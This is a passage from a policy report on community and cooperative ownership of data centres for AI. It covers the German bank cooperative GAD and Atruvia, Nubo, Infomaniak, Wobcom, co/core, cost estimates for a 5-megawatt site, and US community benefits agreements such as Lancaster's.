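In *Cooperative Data Centers*, written for the Institute for the Cooperative Digital Economy, Merk (2026) draws general lessons from GAD. Merk argues that organisations can form a cooperative data centre when sharing one makes them more efficient and spreads their risks, when it brings legal or financial benefits, and when they trust the cooperative way of doing business. GAD's figures make the efficiency gain easy to believe. Risk-sharing matters because a failed software project could badly hurt one small bank, while 400 banks could absorb the loss. The banks probably found trust easier than strangers would have, since they already shared associations and central institutions, some of which also belonged to GAD.

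Merk finds that rising costs and a consolidating market can then push a cooperative towards demutualisation. The economies of scale that lead banks to form a cooperative also give it reason to keep merging, since 1,100 banks may save more by sharing a system than 400 would. GAD had grown through acquisitions, and by 2010 Germany's cooperative banks had only two large data-centre companies left, GAD in the north-west and Fiducia IT AG in the south and east. Each was paying to develop its own banking software, at a time when customers expected to bank online as well as at a branch. The banks were also merging, from about 1,100 in 2015 to 672 by BVR's current count.

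GAD shows that a cooperative data centre can succeed, but a single case can't show how often such centres do. GAD was also a favourable case. platform.coop's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers*, which sets out Merk's research plan, gives GAD's 50 successful years as a reason for choosing it and says the study aims to demonstrate that cooperative data centres are viable and can grow. A study of cooperatives that failed early might have produced a longer list of conditions. Merk's conclusion is more guarded than the plan: the promise for AI is "real, but narrow", and depends on stable financing, concrete benefits and governance that can cope with growth. Nimmannorrawong, in *Cooperative Interventions in the AI Stack*, takes the study to show that cooperative data centres are economically viable, particularly with help from public institutions. GAD supports that claim for banking,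 but AI is much harder to finance.

### Nine years to a merger

In 2005 the heads of GAD and Fiducia both expected the banks to end up with a single provider. But GAD's head ruled out a quick merger because moving every bank to one system would have cost more than they could finance. Exploratory talks that began in 2006 failed, and the two companies tried again in 2010 and 2011 under heavy pressure to cut costs. According to Heineberg, a geographer who has followed both companies, the federal cartel office approved a merger in May 2012, but the talks collapsed that July. They resumed at the end of 2013. In October 2014 both supervisory boards voted unanimously for the merger, and GAD's general assembly and Fiducia's shareholders then approved it.

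The merger took effect on 1 July 2015. The new company, Fiducia & GAD IT AG, was limited by shares, so GAD's cooperative form ended. In *Innovationsschub für die genossenschaftliche Banken-IT*, the company's chief executive, Bruns (2015), promised savings of about €125 million a year once all the banks used the same software. That averages roughly €114,000 a year for each of the 1,100 banks, and Bruns said they would receive the savings as owners, through lower costs.

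GAD's former customers had to make most of the changes, because the common system was based on Fiducia's software with parts of GAD's added. Groups of five to seven neighbouring banks prepared together for months and switched over on the same weekend. By the end of 2019 the company had moved 341 banks this way and had six left.

The change reduced the group's profit, which fell from €31.1 million in 2017 to €6.5 million in 2018, partly because the group was compensating banks that had switched. Those banks were also owners of the group, so the fall was less worrying than it would be at a company not owned by its customers. It is unclear whether the banks got the promised savings. They paid more in 2019, when Fiducia & GAD's revenue rose by €72 million, but they also bought more, and part of the increase came from a levy for a new digital sales platform.

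### The banks still own it

platform.coop describes Fiducia as GAD's "corporate competitor", and Nimmannorrawong warns that successful cooperatives risk "corporate capture". Those phrases suggest that outside investors took GAD away from its users. The shareholder registers of the merged company and of Atruvia, its present name, show otherwise. The figures for 2025 come from Atruvia's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, its annual report.

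| Shareholder | End of 2019 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional holding companies of the cooperative banks | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Cooperative banks directly | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Other companies, mostly cooperative | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Private banks | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The data centre is no longer a cooperative, but the cooperative banks still hold about 98% of its shares, directly or through their holding companies. Cooperative banks probably owned Fiducia's shares before the merger, since outsiders would otherwise have ended up with a larger part of the new company.

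The change of legal form still affects control. A bank that belonged to GAD could vote in its general assembly. Today it usually owns part of a regional holding company, which votes at Atruvia's shareholder meeting. That meeting elects the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. Votes now depend on shares, and the holding companies could in principle sell theirs to an outside investor, though nothing in the register suggests that they have started to.

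The banks also have less choice than before. When GAD and Fiducia were separate, a dissatisfied bank could point to another cooperative provider. Atruvia now serves just over 720 banks and had revenue of €1.894 billion in 2025. A bank that dislikes its service can complain as an owner, but leaving would be difficult because changing systems takes months of preparation. Many owners can therefore depend on a single supplier and be protected only to the extent that they can influence its board.

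### From bank accounts to AI models

GAD's customers needed much the same services every day and had few other suppliers to choose from. That made its income predictable and let it spread the cost of one system over hundreds of banks. Hospitals, universities or public offices that run open-weight models for routine work might form a similar group. Frontier developers would not, because a cooperative that tried to keep up with their growth would have to ask its members for much more capital every year. OpenAI's compute, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year.

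The banks' data centre company also spent far less than a frontier AI developer does. Fiducia & GAD invested about €184 million in 2019, including a new campus in Karlsruhe. It financed the campus and earlier spending on data centres partly with long-term loans from DZ Bank, the cooperative banks' own central bank. Few other groups of users have their own bank to borrow from. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 was more than four times Atruvia's revenue for all of 2025. A cooperative like GAD could give its members a dependable place to run models, but it could not compete with the hyperscalers to supply a frontier developer.

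Members of an AI cooperative could leave more easily than GAD's banks could. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can move it to a cloud company whenever that is cheaper, and the remaining members must then cover the fixed costs. The shortage of chips in 2026 helps a cooperative keep its members, because renting elsewhere is expensive. The cooperative would also have to survive the years when chips are plentiful, and long contracts with its members would help.

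Banking regulation provided scrutiny that AI users might have to arrange for themselves. In 2018 Germany's central bank inspected Fiducia & GAD on behalf of the financial regulator. The company had outside auditors check its fixes, regularly reported its progress to customers and sent every customer the second part of the inspection report. The banks could therefore see a good deal of what their supplier was doing, but the public saw much less, and cooperative ownership alone would not have changed that.

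GAD owned its data centre but depended on IBM for its mainframes and much of its core software. Atruvia's latest report describes growing concentration among a few dominant suppliers of hardware, software and IT services. An AI cooperative would have to buy its chips from Nvidia or one of the few alternatives, and as a small customer it would have little say over price or delivery. It would own its machines and decide what to run on them, but much of its income would still go to the chip designer.

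GAD is also weak evidence for data centres owned by local residents. Merk's plan describes two models. In one, organisations with similar aims own the data centre they use, as GAD's members did. In the other, residents own it, share the profit and can cut its energy supply when the town needs the power. Residents of Münster had no vote in GAD as residents, and neither did those of Koblenz or Oldenburg when GAD closed its offices there.

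The term "community-owned data centre" covers both models. *A Future Vision of Data Centres* (Rice, 2025) reports that researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin said the term has no fixed meaning. The difference between the models matters because users and neighbours can have conflicting interests. A bank wants cheap, uninterrupted computing, while someone living beside the site may want less noise and water use, even if the computing then costs more.

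## Community-owned computing today

Some users, employees and towns already own part of the computing they rely on. Most of it handles email, file storage and websites, and little of it runs AI. Nubo in Belgium, Infomaniak in Switzerland, Wobcom in Germany and the online network co/core offer alternatives to the large cloud companies, but they differ in who owns the machines and who has a vote.

### Email for a thousand members

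Nubo is a Belgian cooperative that provides email, online storage, calendars and domain names on its own servers. According to Rice, customers become members when they buy a service and can then take part in decisions. Before the launch, *Nubo, une coopérative belge pour un mail libéré des GAFAM* (Berthier, 2021) described plans to have members make decisions at general assemblies and to keep the data in Belgium.

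Nubo is very small, with 1,154 shareholders and 854 subscriptions, according to Commons Hub Brussels' *Nubo Install Party*, an invitation to an evening for new users. Some people evidently hold shares to support the cooperative without using it. *Ma migration vers nubo coop*, one user's account of switching, gives 794 members and 465 subscriptions. That count is probably older, so Nubo seems to be growing. In 2024 its turnover was €34,980 and it lost €1,200, compared with a loss of €21,595 two years earlier, according to Signumi's *Nubo*, a page of company data. That turnover would hardly pay one full-time engineer, and a single server with eight AI chips costs several times as much.

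Nubo's members own the machines and decide how to run them, and the cooperative has promised to spend any profit on social aims. Few other providers spread control so widely. But Nubo has never had to raise as much money as AI requires, so it's unclear whether its members would stay in charge if it did.

### Infomaniak gave up on employee ownership

Infomaniak, a cloud company in Geneva, is much larger, with more than 300 employees and about 300,000 paying clients, according to its spokesperson Jacobsen (2026) in *Infomaniak announces its planned listing on the Swiss stock exchange*. It runs websites, cloud servers and an office suite with an AI assistant, and its 2025 revenue was CHF 55.9 million.

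Infomaniak's employees never held most of the company, although Rice called it a workers' cooperative in December 2025. The founder, Boris Siegenthaler, gave staff some shares every year, and 36 employees held 25% of the capital by May 2026. Infomaniak (2026) gives two reasons for then abandoning this plan. If several employee-shareholders left at once, the company would have had to buy back their shares, perhaps at a price it couldn't afford. And if Siegenthaler died, investors would have approached his heirs immediately. A cooperative largely avoids the buyback problem, because it generally returns only what departing members paid in.

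On 13 May 2026 Infomaniak's founder and employee-shareholders unanimously gave a majority of the votes to a new public-interest foundation, which the canton of Geneva supervises. The company listed on the Swiss stock exchange on 1 October by merging into an already listed company. SIX (2026), which runs the exchange, valued the listed shares at about CHF 262 million at the opening price.

The foundation keeps its majority of the votes through a special class of shares. According to Infomaniak's *Investor relations*, these have a tenth of the face value of the traded shares. If each carries one vote, as each traded share does, the foundation needs only about 9% of the nominal capital (0.1 ÷ 1.1) to hold half the votes. La Télé's *Infomaniak fait une entrée remarquée à la Bourse suisse sur SIX* (2026) still calls Siegenthaler the majority shareholder, which may be true of the capital but is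 no longer true of the votes. He chairs the foundation's four-person board for its first three years.

This structure protects Infomaniak well against a takeover, since no buyer can gain control without the foundation's consent. It does much less for users and staff. Customers can now buy shares, but all the traded shares together can't outvote the foundation, and only about 30 employees own any. Infomaniak has reinvested all its profits since 2017, but in future the foundation may receive up to 5% of annual profit for its public projects, and shareholders may receive dividends. As a listed company, Infomaniak must now publish its results twice a year, and it has also promised an annual report on how well it keeps to the foundation's principles.

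Infomaniak is best known for reusing heat. Its newest data centre sits under a housing district and supplies it with heat equal to all the electricity the centre consumes. This warms 6,000 households in winter and provides hot water for 20,000 people's showers in summer. The company has published the design so that others can copy it. Neighbours benefit from the heat, but receiving it gives them no say in how the data centre is run.

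### Five floors in Wolfsburg

Wobcom is a telecommunications company in Wolfsburg with about 100 employees. The trade-directory entry *WOBCOM* lists it as a wholly owned subsidiary of Stadtwerke Wolfsburg AG, the municipal utility. Wobcom's data centre is in an office tower in the middle of the city. *Wobcom Expands Data Center in Wolfsburg* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the company added a fifth floor in October 2025 and had already leased it to a private firm that hosts cloud services and games.

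Much of the business is colocation, in which customers install their own servers and pay for space, power and network links. Wobcom's *Colocation im Rechenzentrum Wolfsburg* (2025) advertises this to local companies and to outside firms that want a presence in the region. The city's company controls the site, but its tenants own many of the machines and decide what to run on them. Residents can influence Wobcom only indirectly, by electing the politicians who oversee the utility. The rent goes to a municipal company rather than to private investors, so residents benefit from it.

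Rice reports that André Ullrich, who leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute, thinks Wobcom comes close to being community-owned. He believes power should lie with "the people running, maintaining and using the data centre", and Wobcom does not fully meet that standard. Infomaniak does not meet it either.

### Borrowing a stranger's computer

Members of the fourth project, co/core, run open-weight models for one another on computers they already own, rather than in a data centre. Graze, a company that builds on the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky, released the current version of co/core in June 2026.

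In the computing co-op co/core, a member posts a request, another member's computer runs the model, and both sign a record of the work. The requester pays in credits, each worth roughly one token, the short piece of text a language model reads or writes at a time. New users start with a million credits, according to Graze's *A small, federated compute co-op called co/core*. When someone spends 10,000, the machine's owner receives 9,500 and a common fund receives 500. Every month the fund pays out what it has collected to all active users.

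Graze built this version after two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suddenly went offline. The US government suspended foreigners' access to them on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had no clean way to block only foreigners, so everyone lost access, three days after the models launched. People running open-weight models on their own machines could have kept working.

co/core is still an experiment. Graze warns members not to use it for confidential work, which rules out most of what a clinic or council would want from it. Its goals include getting people to use the network many days in a row, which suggests that few do yet. The idea of a dividend comes from the cooperative tradition, but Graze describes no member vote, so the company apparently sets the rules, including the 5% charge. The records of members' jobs are stored in their own accounts, so members could in theory move to a competing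 exchange, but so far there is only one exchange.

Others have tried to build such a network before. Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* (2026) describes CPUsage, a company from Portland, Oregon, that set out in 2011 to rent people's idle computers and ran out of money in 2014. It also reports that co/core's makers aren't sure whether they are running a business.

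### A definition still under discussion

Wobcom would count as community-owned for people who accept municipal ownership. Others want no role for the state, some would accept any non-profit operator, and some require a collective. Ullrich acknowledges a "conceptual vagueness" but expects any community-owned data centre to have local roots and probably democratic governance.

The vague label "community" can make a project sound more democratic than it is. Infomaniak's customers and Wobcom's neighbours have no vote, though a reader who knew only the label would probably assume they did.

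The Weizenbaum Institute's *Community Data Centers* describes a project, with funding from the German research ministry, that has held workshops with more than 130 people across four countries to discuss what they would want from a community data centre. The researchers are also studying existing examples. They plan to turn the results into models of ownership and governance, build a prototype and assess whether it is legally, technically and financially feasible.

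Basic questions about community-owned data centres remain unsettled. In *Community-owned data centers for sustainable resilient futures*, Rehak, Zehner and colleagues invite discussion of who the customers should be, how a centre should earn money, how it should handle personal data and how it should share the benefits. It is hard to say how large a centre should be or what it would cost until someone decides who its customers are.

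Community ownership may not settle local disputes either. Ullrich thinks a say over water, noise and construction could change some neighbours' minds about a data centre, but people who want to protect a particular green space would probably still object even if they could own what replaced it.

### American proposals

In the United States, advocates have produced detailed proposals, but it is hard to find an AI data centre that a tribe, town or rural electric cooperative has built or funded. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), a research and advocacy organisation, wants governments, public universities and electric cooperatives to develop data centres for public agencies, researchers and local businesses. Its framework in *The AI Data Center Race and Big Tech Monopoly Power* (Mitchell and Farrell, 2026) includes no example of such a data centre.

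ILSR argues that smaller local facilities could meet many computing needs, though not all. They could respond faster, keep data under local control and make it easier to heat nearby buildings. ILSR also wants public agencies to buy from suppliers other than the dominant cloud companies. Switzerland took a step in that direction in late 2024, when its parliament approved CHF 246.9 million for a government cloud and asked that open-source software and companies headquartered in Switzerland get priority where possible. Firms like Infomaniak could gain a large customer as a result, though this isn't guaranteed.

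Another ILSR proposal would make commercial data centres set aside some of their compute for local use as a condition of approval, much as American cable companies had to provide channels for local television. The town would get computing without buying any machines, but it would still depend on the company that owned them.

ILSR has worked on a similar problem for two decades, helping communities build their own internet networks. *Introducing Technology for Community Good* (Gonsalves, 2026) describes the wider technology programme that ILSR started in December 2026. The comparison with broadband is encouraging only up to a point, because AI chips need replacing after a few years, whereas a town can use its fibre for decades.

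Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, held an online event in September 2026 on alternatives to commercial data centres. One speaker, Matthew Douglas, manages broadband for the public utilities district of the Hoopa Valley Tribe in California. He said the tribe relies heavily on open-source software, partly because it is cheap and partly because the tribe can host it locally. Aspen Digital's *What makes a “good” data center?* describes this use of software but mentions no AI data centre at Hoopa Valley.

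An employee of a large city said at the event that the city was moving most of its own servers to cloud companies because they were more reliable and efficient. The employee also thought small data centres couldn't match the hyperscalers' energy efficiency. Preston Rhea of the consultancy HR&A Advisors replied that a city can start with a single rack, add more as needed, and go back to cloud contracts without a large debt if that fails.

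Rhea's reply shows that trying is cheap, but it doesn't answer the point about efficiency. Infomaniak shows that a fairly small operator can run an efficient building. It reports a PUE below 1.1, which means that cooling and other overheads add less than 10% to the electricity its computing equipment uses. A small operator may still find it harder than a hyperscaler to keep its machines busy, because most schools and council offices close in the evening, while a hyperscaler has customers in many time zones.

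### What a 5-megawatt site could do

Suppose a town or cooperative built a site with 5 megawatts for computing equipment, twice the size of the data centre that Infomaniak plans to open in 2028. At about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the average for OpenAI's machines, it would hold:

5,000 kW ÷ 1.1 kW ≈ 4,500 H100-equivalents

That is about 0.02% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025.

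| Owner or user | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Infomaniak's planned 2.5 MW site, if it held only AI chips | 2,300 | 0.01% |
| A 5 MW community site | 4,500 | 0.02% |
| OpenAI (mostly rented) | 1,743,000 | 9% |
| The five hyperscalers | 14,200,000 | 71% |

It would take more than 3,000 such sites to match the computing capacity the hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. The world's total capacity tripled that year. If it tripled again, a site that added no chips would lose two-thirds of its share.

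For everyday use, though, 5 megawatts is a lot. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each can hold one copy. If the whole site used H100s, which need more power than newer chips for the same work, it could run about 3,400 of them and hold more than 200 copies. If each copy could handle 50 conversations at once, the site could serve over 10,000 people simultaneously. That would probably be enough for the schools, clinics and councils of a region. Staff could draft letters, summarise records, translate documents or write software without sending their data to an outside company. The site could also adapt an existing model to a local language or a particular kind of paperwork.

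A community-owned data centre with 4,500 chips could not train a frontier model, which Barnett estimates takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A training run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would take 4,500 similar chips more than five years, and by then the model would be badly out of date. The community would have to keep using models that someone else had trained.

### What it would cost

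OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of what it costs to rent this much computing. If its capacity grew steadily in 2025, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts, so its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion works out at about $13 million per megawatt a year. At that price, 5 megawatts would cost about $65 million a year. A small customer would probably pay more, especially after the 2026 price rises.

Buying would require more money upfront. If each H100-equivalent costs $20,000 to $30,000 with its server and networking, and the building costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, the total is roughly $140 million to $210 million, most of it for chips. For comparison, the prospectus for Infomaniak's listing valued the entire company at CHF 200 million. The German banks' data-centre company invested about as much in 2019, so a large group of established institutions could afford such a site, but few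 towns could.

Cheap local electricity wouldn't help much. With a PUE of 1.1, the site would use about 48 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost just under $5 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chips lasted five years, replacing them would cost around $18 million to $27 million a year.

A community can start much smaller, as Rhea suggests. Two eight-chip servers would cost perhaps $320,000 to $480,000 on the same assumptions, plus staff and a suitable room, and would draw about 23 kilowatts. A council or hospital could use them to test whether an open-weight model is good enough before committing to more. A town could instead press for a share of a commercial site's computing capacity. If a 100-megawatt data centre set aside 5% of its compute under ILSR's proposal, the town would get as much as it would from its own 5-megawatt site. It would avoid the purchase cost, but it would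 lose the computing if the company closed the site or found a way out of the agreement.

### A way out for some users

Community data centres would make little difference to who owns the world's AI chips. The stronger argument for them is that they give people a way to leave a large provider. A council that runs its own open-weight model can refuse a price rise, and nobody can change or withdraw the model without the council's knowledge. The June 2026 shutdown gives even people who are happy with their provider a reason to value this option. Other customers may benefit too, because a cloud company has to be more careful about raising prices if its customers can credibly threaten to leave.

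An organisation can switch to a community-owned site only for tasks that an open-weight model can do well. If it needs the most capable models, it still has to deal with their developers. A community site may also be too small to take everyone who wants to switch, especially if they all want to do so at once.

The community would also depend on the few companies that supply AI chips and on the developers of open-weight models. It could keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but it would need newer ones to keep up, and developers could stop releasing them. Rob Lach, founder of Love Computing, argued at Aspen Digital's event that the public should own computing hardware rather than commit to any one model, because hardware can run future models. That is a good reason to buy machines, but it assumes that developers will keep releasing good open-weight models.

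A community-owned computing site also does not stop a frontier developer from gaining a decisive lead or planting a hidden loyalty in a model. If that model were open-weight, the community might install it. Local control protects users from some decisions made elsewhere, but they would still need independent experts to examine the model.

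## Agreements between host towns and data-centre developers

Most towns that host a data centre will never own it, but they can sometimes bargain with the company that does. In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises a host community money, services or limits on the project in return for its consent. Americans used these agreements for stadiums, housing and power plants before data centres. Byron, a town of fewer than 3,000 people in New York State, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a solar farm, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026).

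The developer may sign an agreement with the local government, community groups, or both. It might promise to pay into a local fund, hire residents, limit noise or guarantee the value of nearby homes. The community promises to support the project, or at least not to oppose it or sue. If the developer breaks a promise, the other side usually has to give it notice and time to fix the problem before going to court.

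A town can also regulate data centres through a zoning ordinance, which applies to every project and goes through public comment. A contract can cover details of one project that an ordinance would miss. But the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* points out that officials can negotiate a contract with less public involvement, often under non-disclosure agreements.

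### Bargaining before the permits

Developers are in a hurry, so a town that can refuse or delay a permit can ask for a lot. Once it has granted the permit, it has little left to bargain with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* therefore advises local governments to make a signed agreement a condition of approval.

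Towns' threats to refuse data centres have become more credible. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion in American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, according to the same memo. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. By October, large technology companies were promising hosts more money, fewer demands for tax breaks and less secrecy, according to the Associated Press' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026).

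### Ten agreements and their price

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, spent 2026 looking for agreements between data-centre developers and local governments. It started with Lancaster, Pennsylvania, which had published its agreement, and followed up mentions of others in policy blogs and local news. It obtained some texts through public records requests. By summer it had eight agreements, and its *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten.

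These are the agreements researchers could find, so they may not be typical. Most have other names, such as "development agreement", and include community benefits among many other terms. The federation describes all ten as executed, but this seems overstated because it also refers to a "forthcoming final" agreement in St. Louis and, for Warrenton, Missouri, lists a cost-benefit analysis rather than the agreement itself.

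Financial terms are the most common in the ten agreements. Nine deal with taxes and eight with payments to the community, while six cover energy, six cover water and five cover noise.

| Place | Developer's payments to the community | Tax relief for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75% to 100% off tax on equipment for 25 years |
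| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million | None in the agreement |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None from the city |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None |

Cedar Rapids will give back about $29 in tax for every dollar the company pays into the community fund. The city may still gain overall, because it expects up to $1 billion in property tax before the rebate and would keep nearly half. The deal's value to the city depends on whether the company would have come without the rebate, which is very hard for a city to know. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments refuse to commit to tax breaks for more than five years without a chance to renegotiate.

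### Which promises can a town enforce?

A promise is easiest to enforce if it includes a measurable numerical target and a penalty that doesn't require a lawsuit. El Paso, Texas, can cut the developer's tax grants if the project creates fewer than 50 full-time jobs. Warrenton's developer must create 70 jobs or make extra payments. The federation's own descriptions of these two agreements contradict its conclusion that none of the agreements contains binding requirements on employment.

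Other promises are weak. In Pima County, Arizona, the agreement presents the developer's contributions as projections and leaves payment to the developer's discretion. The St. Louis developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half its energy from renewable sources within five years. If it fails, it only has to "endeavor" to buy renewable energy credits, as Columbia Law School notes.

Even a clear promise may go unenforced if a small town can't afford a long lawsuit against a rich company. Several people the federation interviewed knew of no data centre that had ever closed, so nobody has tested the terms on clearing up an abandoned site.

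### Lancaster's water limit

Lancaster negotiated its agreement in late 2025 with three companies that own the sites of the planned Lancaster AI Hub. The hub will have three buildings on two campuses, about two million square feet of floor space and roughly 300 staff. Its first tenant is the cloud company CoreWeave.

The federation's comparison gives Lancaster's water limit as 20,000 gallons a day. The November 2025 draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) and the city's summary, *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, both apply that limit to each campus, so the whole hub may use 40,000 gallons a day, or about 150,000 litres. The limit covers only municipal water.

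This is far below the 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day that the previous user consumed, but the developers gave up little by agreeing to it. WITF's *Data centers' water allotment to be 80% less than former printing plants* (2025) reports that they had told the regional water regulator in September, before the draft, that each site would average under 20,000 gallons. The agreement turned that forecast into a daily maximum, which will matter if their plans change. The city supplies the water and can presumably check its meters, but the draft requires no regular public report on water use.

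The agreement requires all electricity to be "Derived from Clean Energy Sources", but owners can meet this requirement by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States while using ordinary grid power. An owner with a ten-year clean-energy contract when a building opens has met the requirement for the agreement's full 20 years. If the contract covers only 80% of the electricity, the owner makes a single payment of $2.5 million or $5 million, depending on the campus. The agreement doesn't specify how many megawatts the hub will use.

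Neither campus may exceed the noise level that nearby homes had before construction. The city can ask an owner to check this after a complaint, but only once every two years.

### Who controls the $20 million

The owners will pay $10 million into a fund for economic development and $10 million into one for clean energy and sustainability. The draft assigns all of these payments to the two buildings on the eastern campus. The owners will pay nothing into either fund for the western building, which has about half the floor space, unless it falls short on clean energy. OpenAI paid roughly $13 million a year to rent a megawatt of computing in 2025, and at that rate $20 million would rent one megawatt for about 18 months.

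Under Lancaster's agreement, a committee of six, including two representatives of the owners, will decide how to spend the economic development money. Lancaster could have kept more control. Another Pennsylvania agreement, Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), lets the township spend the developer's payments "in its sole discretion".

The data-centre owners must back their payments to Lancaster with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, which the city can draw on if they miss a payment. For other breaches, the owners have 30 to 60 days to fix the problem before the city can seek a court order, which could stop operations. Residents can't enforce the agreement themselves.

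The city started negotiating late. Its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that the zoning rules already allowed the data centres, and demolition began that summer. The city could still offer an exemption from the stricter rules it was preparing, and did, though the western campus must submit its plans within two years to qualify. In its memo, the federation blames the late start for the lack of hiring targets, air monitoring and an independent community board. Elsewhere in the memo, it praises Lancaster for acting before key approvals, which the dates in the agreement contradict. The late start is a plausible explanation for the missing terms, but Lancaster still got more detailed environmental terms than most of the other nine places, so it evidently had some bargaining power left.

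Residents had even less influence than the city. A member of the group Lancaster Stands Up complained that officials had quietly classified the data centres as warehouses, according to The Keystone's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025). The group also said it received the text only two days before the council voted. In November 2026, residents of Olyphant, another Pennsylvania town, urged their council to reject a settlement with a developer. The council voted five to two to accept it, along with a $101 million agreement that left out the local school district, according to *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (Bolus, 2026).

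Lancaster will receive money, enforceable local limits and a yearly report on where the hub's electricity comes from, but it won't have any say over what the AI is used for. CoreWeave, the tenant, isn't a party to the agreement, and no term covers who may rent its chips or what they may run on them. None of the other nine agreements, as the federation describes them, gives the host such a say either. The federation's memo suggests that future agreements could include terms on AI operations, but both the landlord and the tenant would have to accept them.

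### Free Wi-Fi in Eatonville

A promise made outside a contract gives a town much less than one written into it. In Eatonville, Florida, the hosting company HostDime is building a data centre of about 100,000 square feet on the former grounds of a boarding school for Black students. *HostDime breaks ground on Eatonville data center* (Bell, 2021) reports that the company had committed to free Wi-Fi for residents when construction began in May 2021.

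HostDime's chief executive now calls free home Wi-Fi "not sustainable", and the company instead offers public Wi-Fi from an antenna on the roof. HostDime also promised scholarships and technical training once the building was complete, but it is unclear whether it will provide them. Planetizen's *A data center developer is going back on its promises* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site Capital B, reports that no binding agreement backed the promises.

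HostDime may be right about the cost, since connecting every home is a continuing expense. The company had also blamed the pandemic for earlier delays. But a contract would have required it to negotiate a replacement with the town instead of choosing one itself.

HostDime has accrued fines from the town of $250 a day since it missed a July 2025 deadline to open, and the total had reached $99,250 by 1 September 2026. The fines are small for a project of this size and evidently didn't get the building open quickly. The council considered doubling the daily fine but decided to meet the company first, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Eatonville puts off decision on higher fines for delayed data center* (2026).

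### A share in the building

Some advocates want host communities to own part of the data centre. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, recommends giving them free shares, or interest-free loans to buy shares. It cites the Morongo Band of Mission Indians, a Native American tribe near Palm Springs, California, which has invested in a power transmission line and plans to spend the payments it receives on renewable energy infrastructure. The institute's *Enable Partial Ownership or Carried Shares of Profit Provisions* adds that this may work only where a community already has an organisation able to receive and manage the money, as a tribe usually does.

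A share can keep paying for as long as the project makes money and, unlike a fixed payment, can pay more as profits rise. The owner of a share also bears some of the risk, which is why AI Now suggests free shares. But AI Now's example of a community share is in a power line, and none of the ten agreements gives a community a comparable share in a data centre. Such a share may exist, but neither AI Now nor the federation names one.

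*Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) proposes a "community equity endowment". Developers and investors would put some of their shares into a fund, which would pay out only if the project succeeded. Residents would oversee the fund and could take their payouts in cash or computing time.

CoreWeave rents its data-centre space in Lancaster, so a share in the companies that own the space would bring in rent and perhaps a vote on the next lease, but no control over the computing.

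Formal ownership of a data centre's equipment can give a town little control over it. Warrenton, a city that had 8,429 residents in 2020, will take legal title to the data centre's equipment and lease it back to the developer, issuing $85 billion in bonds as part of the arrangement. This is meant to exempt the equipment from property tax. The developer pays most local taxing bodies 25% of what it would otherwise owe, and the city gains no evident say over how the equipment is used.

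### Bidding against the next town

A town that asks for too much may lose the project to a neighbour. Goetzel and colleagues argue that secretive site selection sets local governments against one another, and that most officials take the first offer or negotiate only its details. Mahoney (2026) reports in *After White Town Rejected a Data Center, Developers Targeted a Black Area* that one group of developers failed to build a large campus in a mostly white county in Georgia and then proposed one near Black communities in Colleton County, South Carolina.

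The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* objects that each agreement covers only one project, and that a few residents may trade away everyone else's opposition. It describes legislation as much stronger. The federation's memo recommends that states require a robust agreement before they approve or subsidise a large data centre. If every town in a state had to demand the same minimum, a developer couldn't avoid it by moving to another town in that state, and towns with more bargaining power could still ask for more.

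Pennsylvania has tried a milder version. Governor Josh Shapiro set standards on energy costs, openness, jobs and the environment that developers must meet to qualify for certain state tax incentives. *Shapiro's pivot* (Malone, 2026) reports that none of the projects the state had fast-tracked had signed up by late October 2026. On 4 December, Amazon and the data-centre company QTS agreed to follow the standards, according to *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements* (Jad, 2026). Amazon's commitment covers its projects in three north-eastern counties. The standards are not yet a minimum for every town, because developers who don't need the incentives can ignore them.

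A binding state minimum would stop towns in that state from undercutting one another on the terms it covered, but states would still compete. A minimum in Georgia alone, for example, would not have stopped the developers who went from Georgia to South Carolina. Only a national minimum would stop states from undercutting one another in the same way, but the Trump administration has favoured deregulating data centres.

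## The European Union's reporting duty for data centres

Resource disclosure is a legal duty on data-centre operators to report how much electricity and water their sites use. These figures could help a town negotiate with a developer by showing what the developer's other sites use. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), which revised the European Union's energy efficiency law, introduced such a duty, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty is mainly meant to save energy and water. The reports also contain facts that would help outsiders work out who owns Europe's computing capacity, but the public sees very little of what operators report.

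### Which data centres must report

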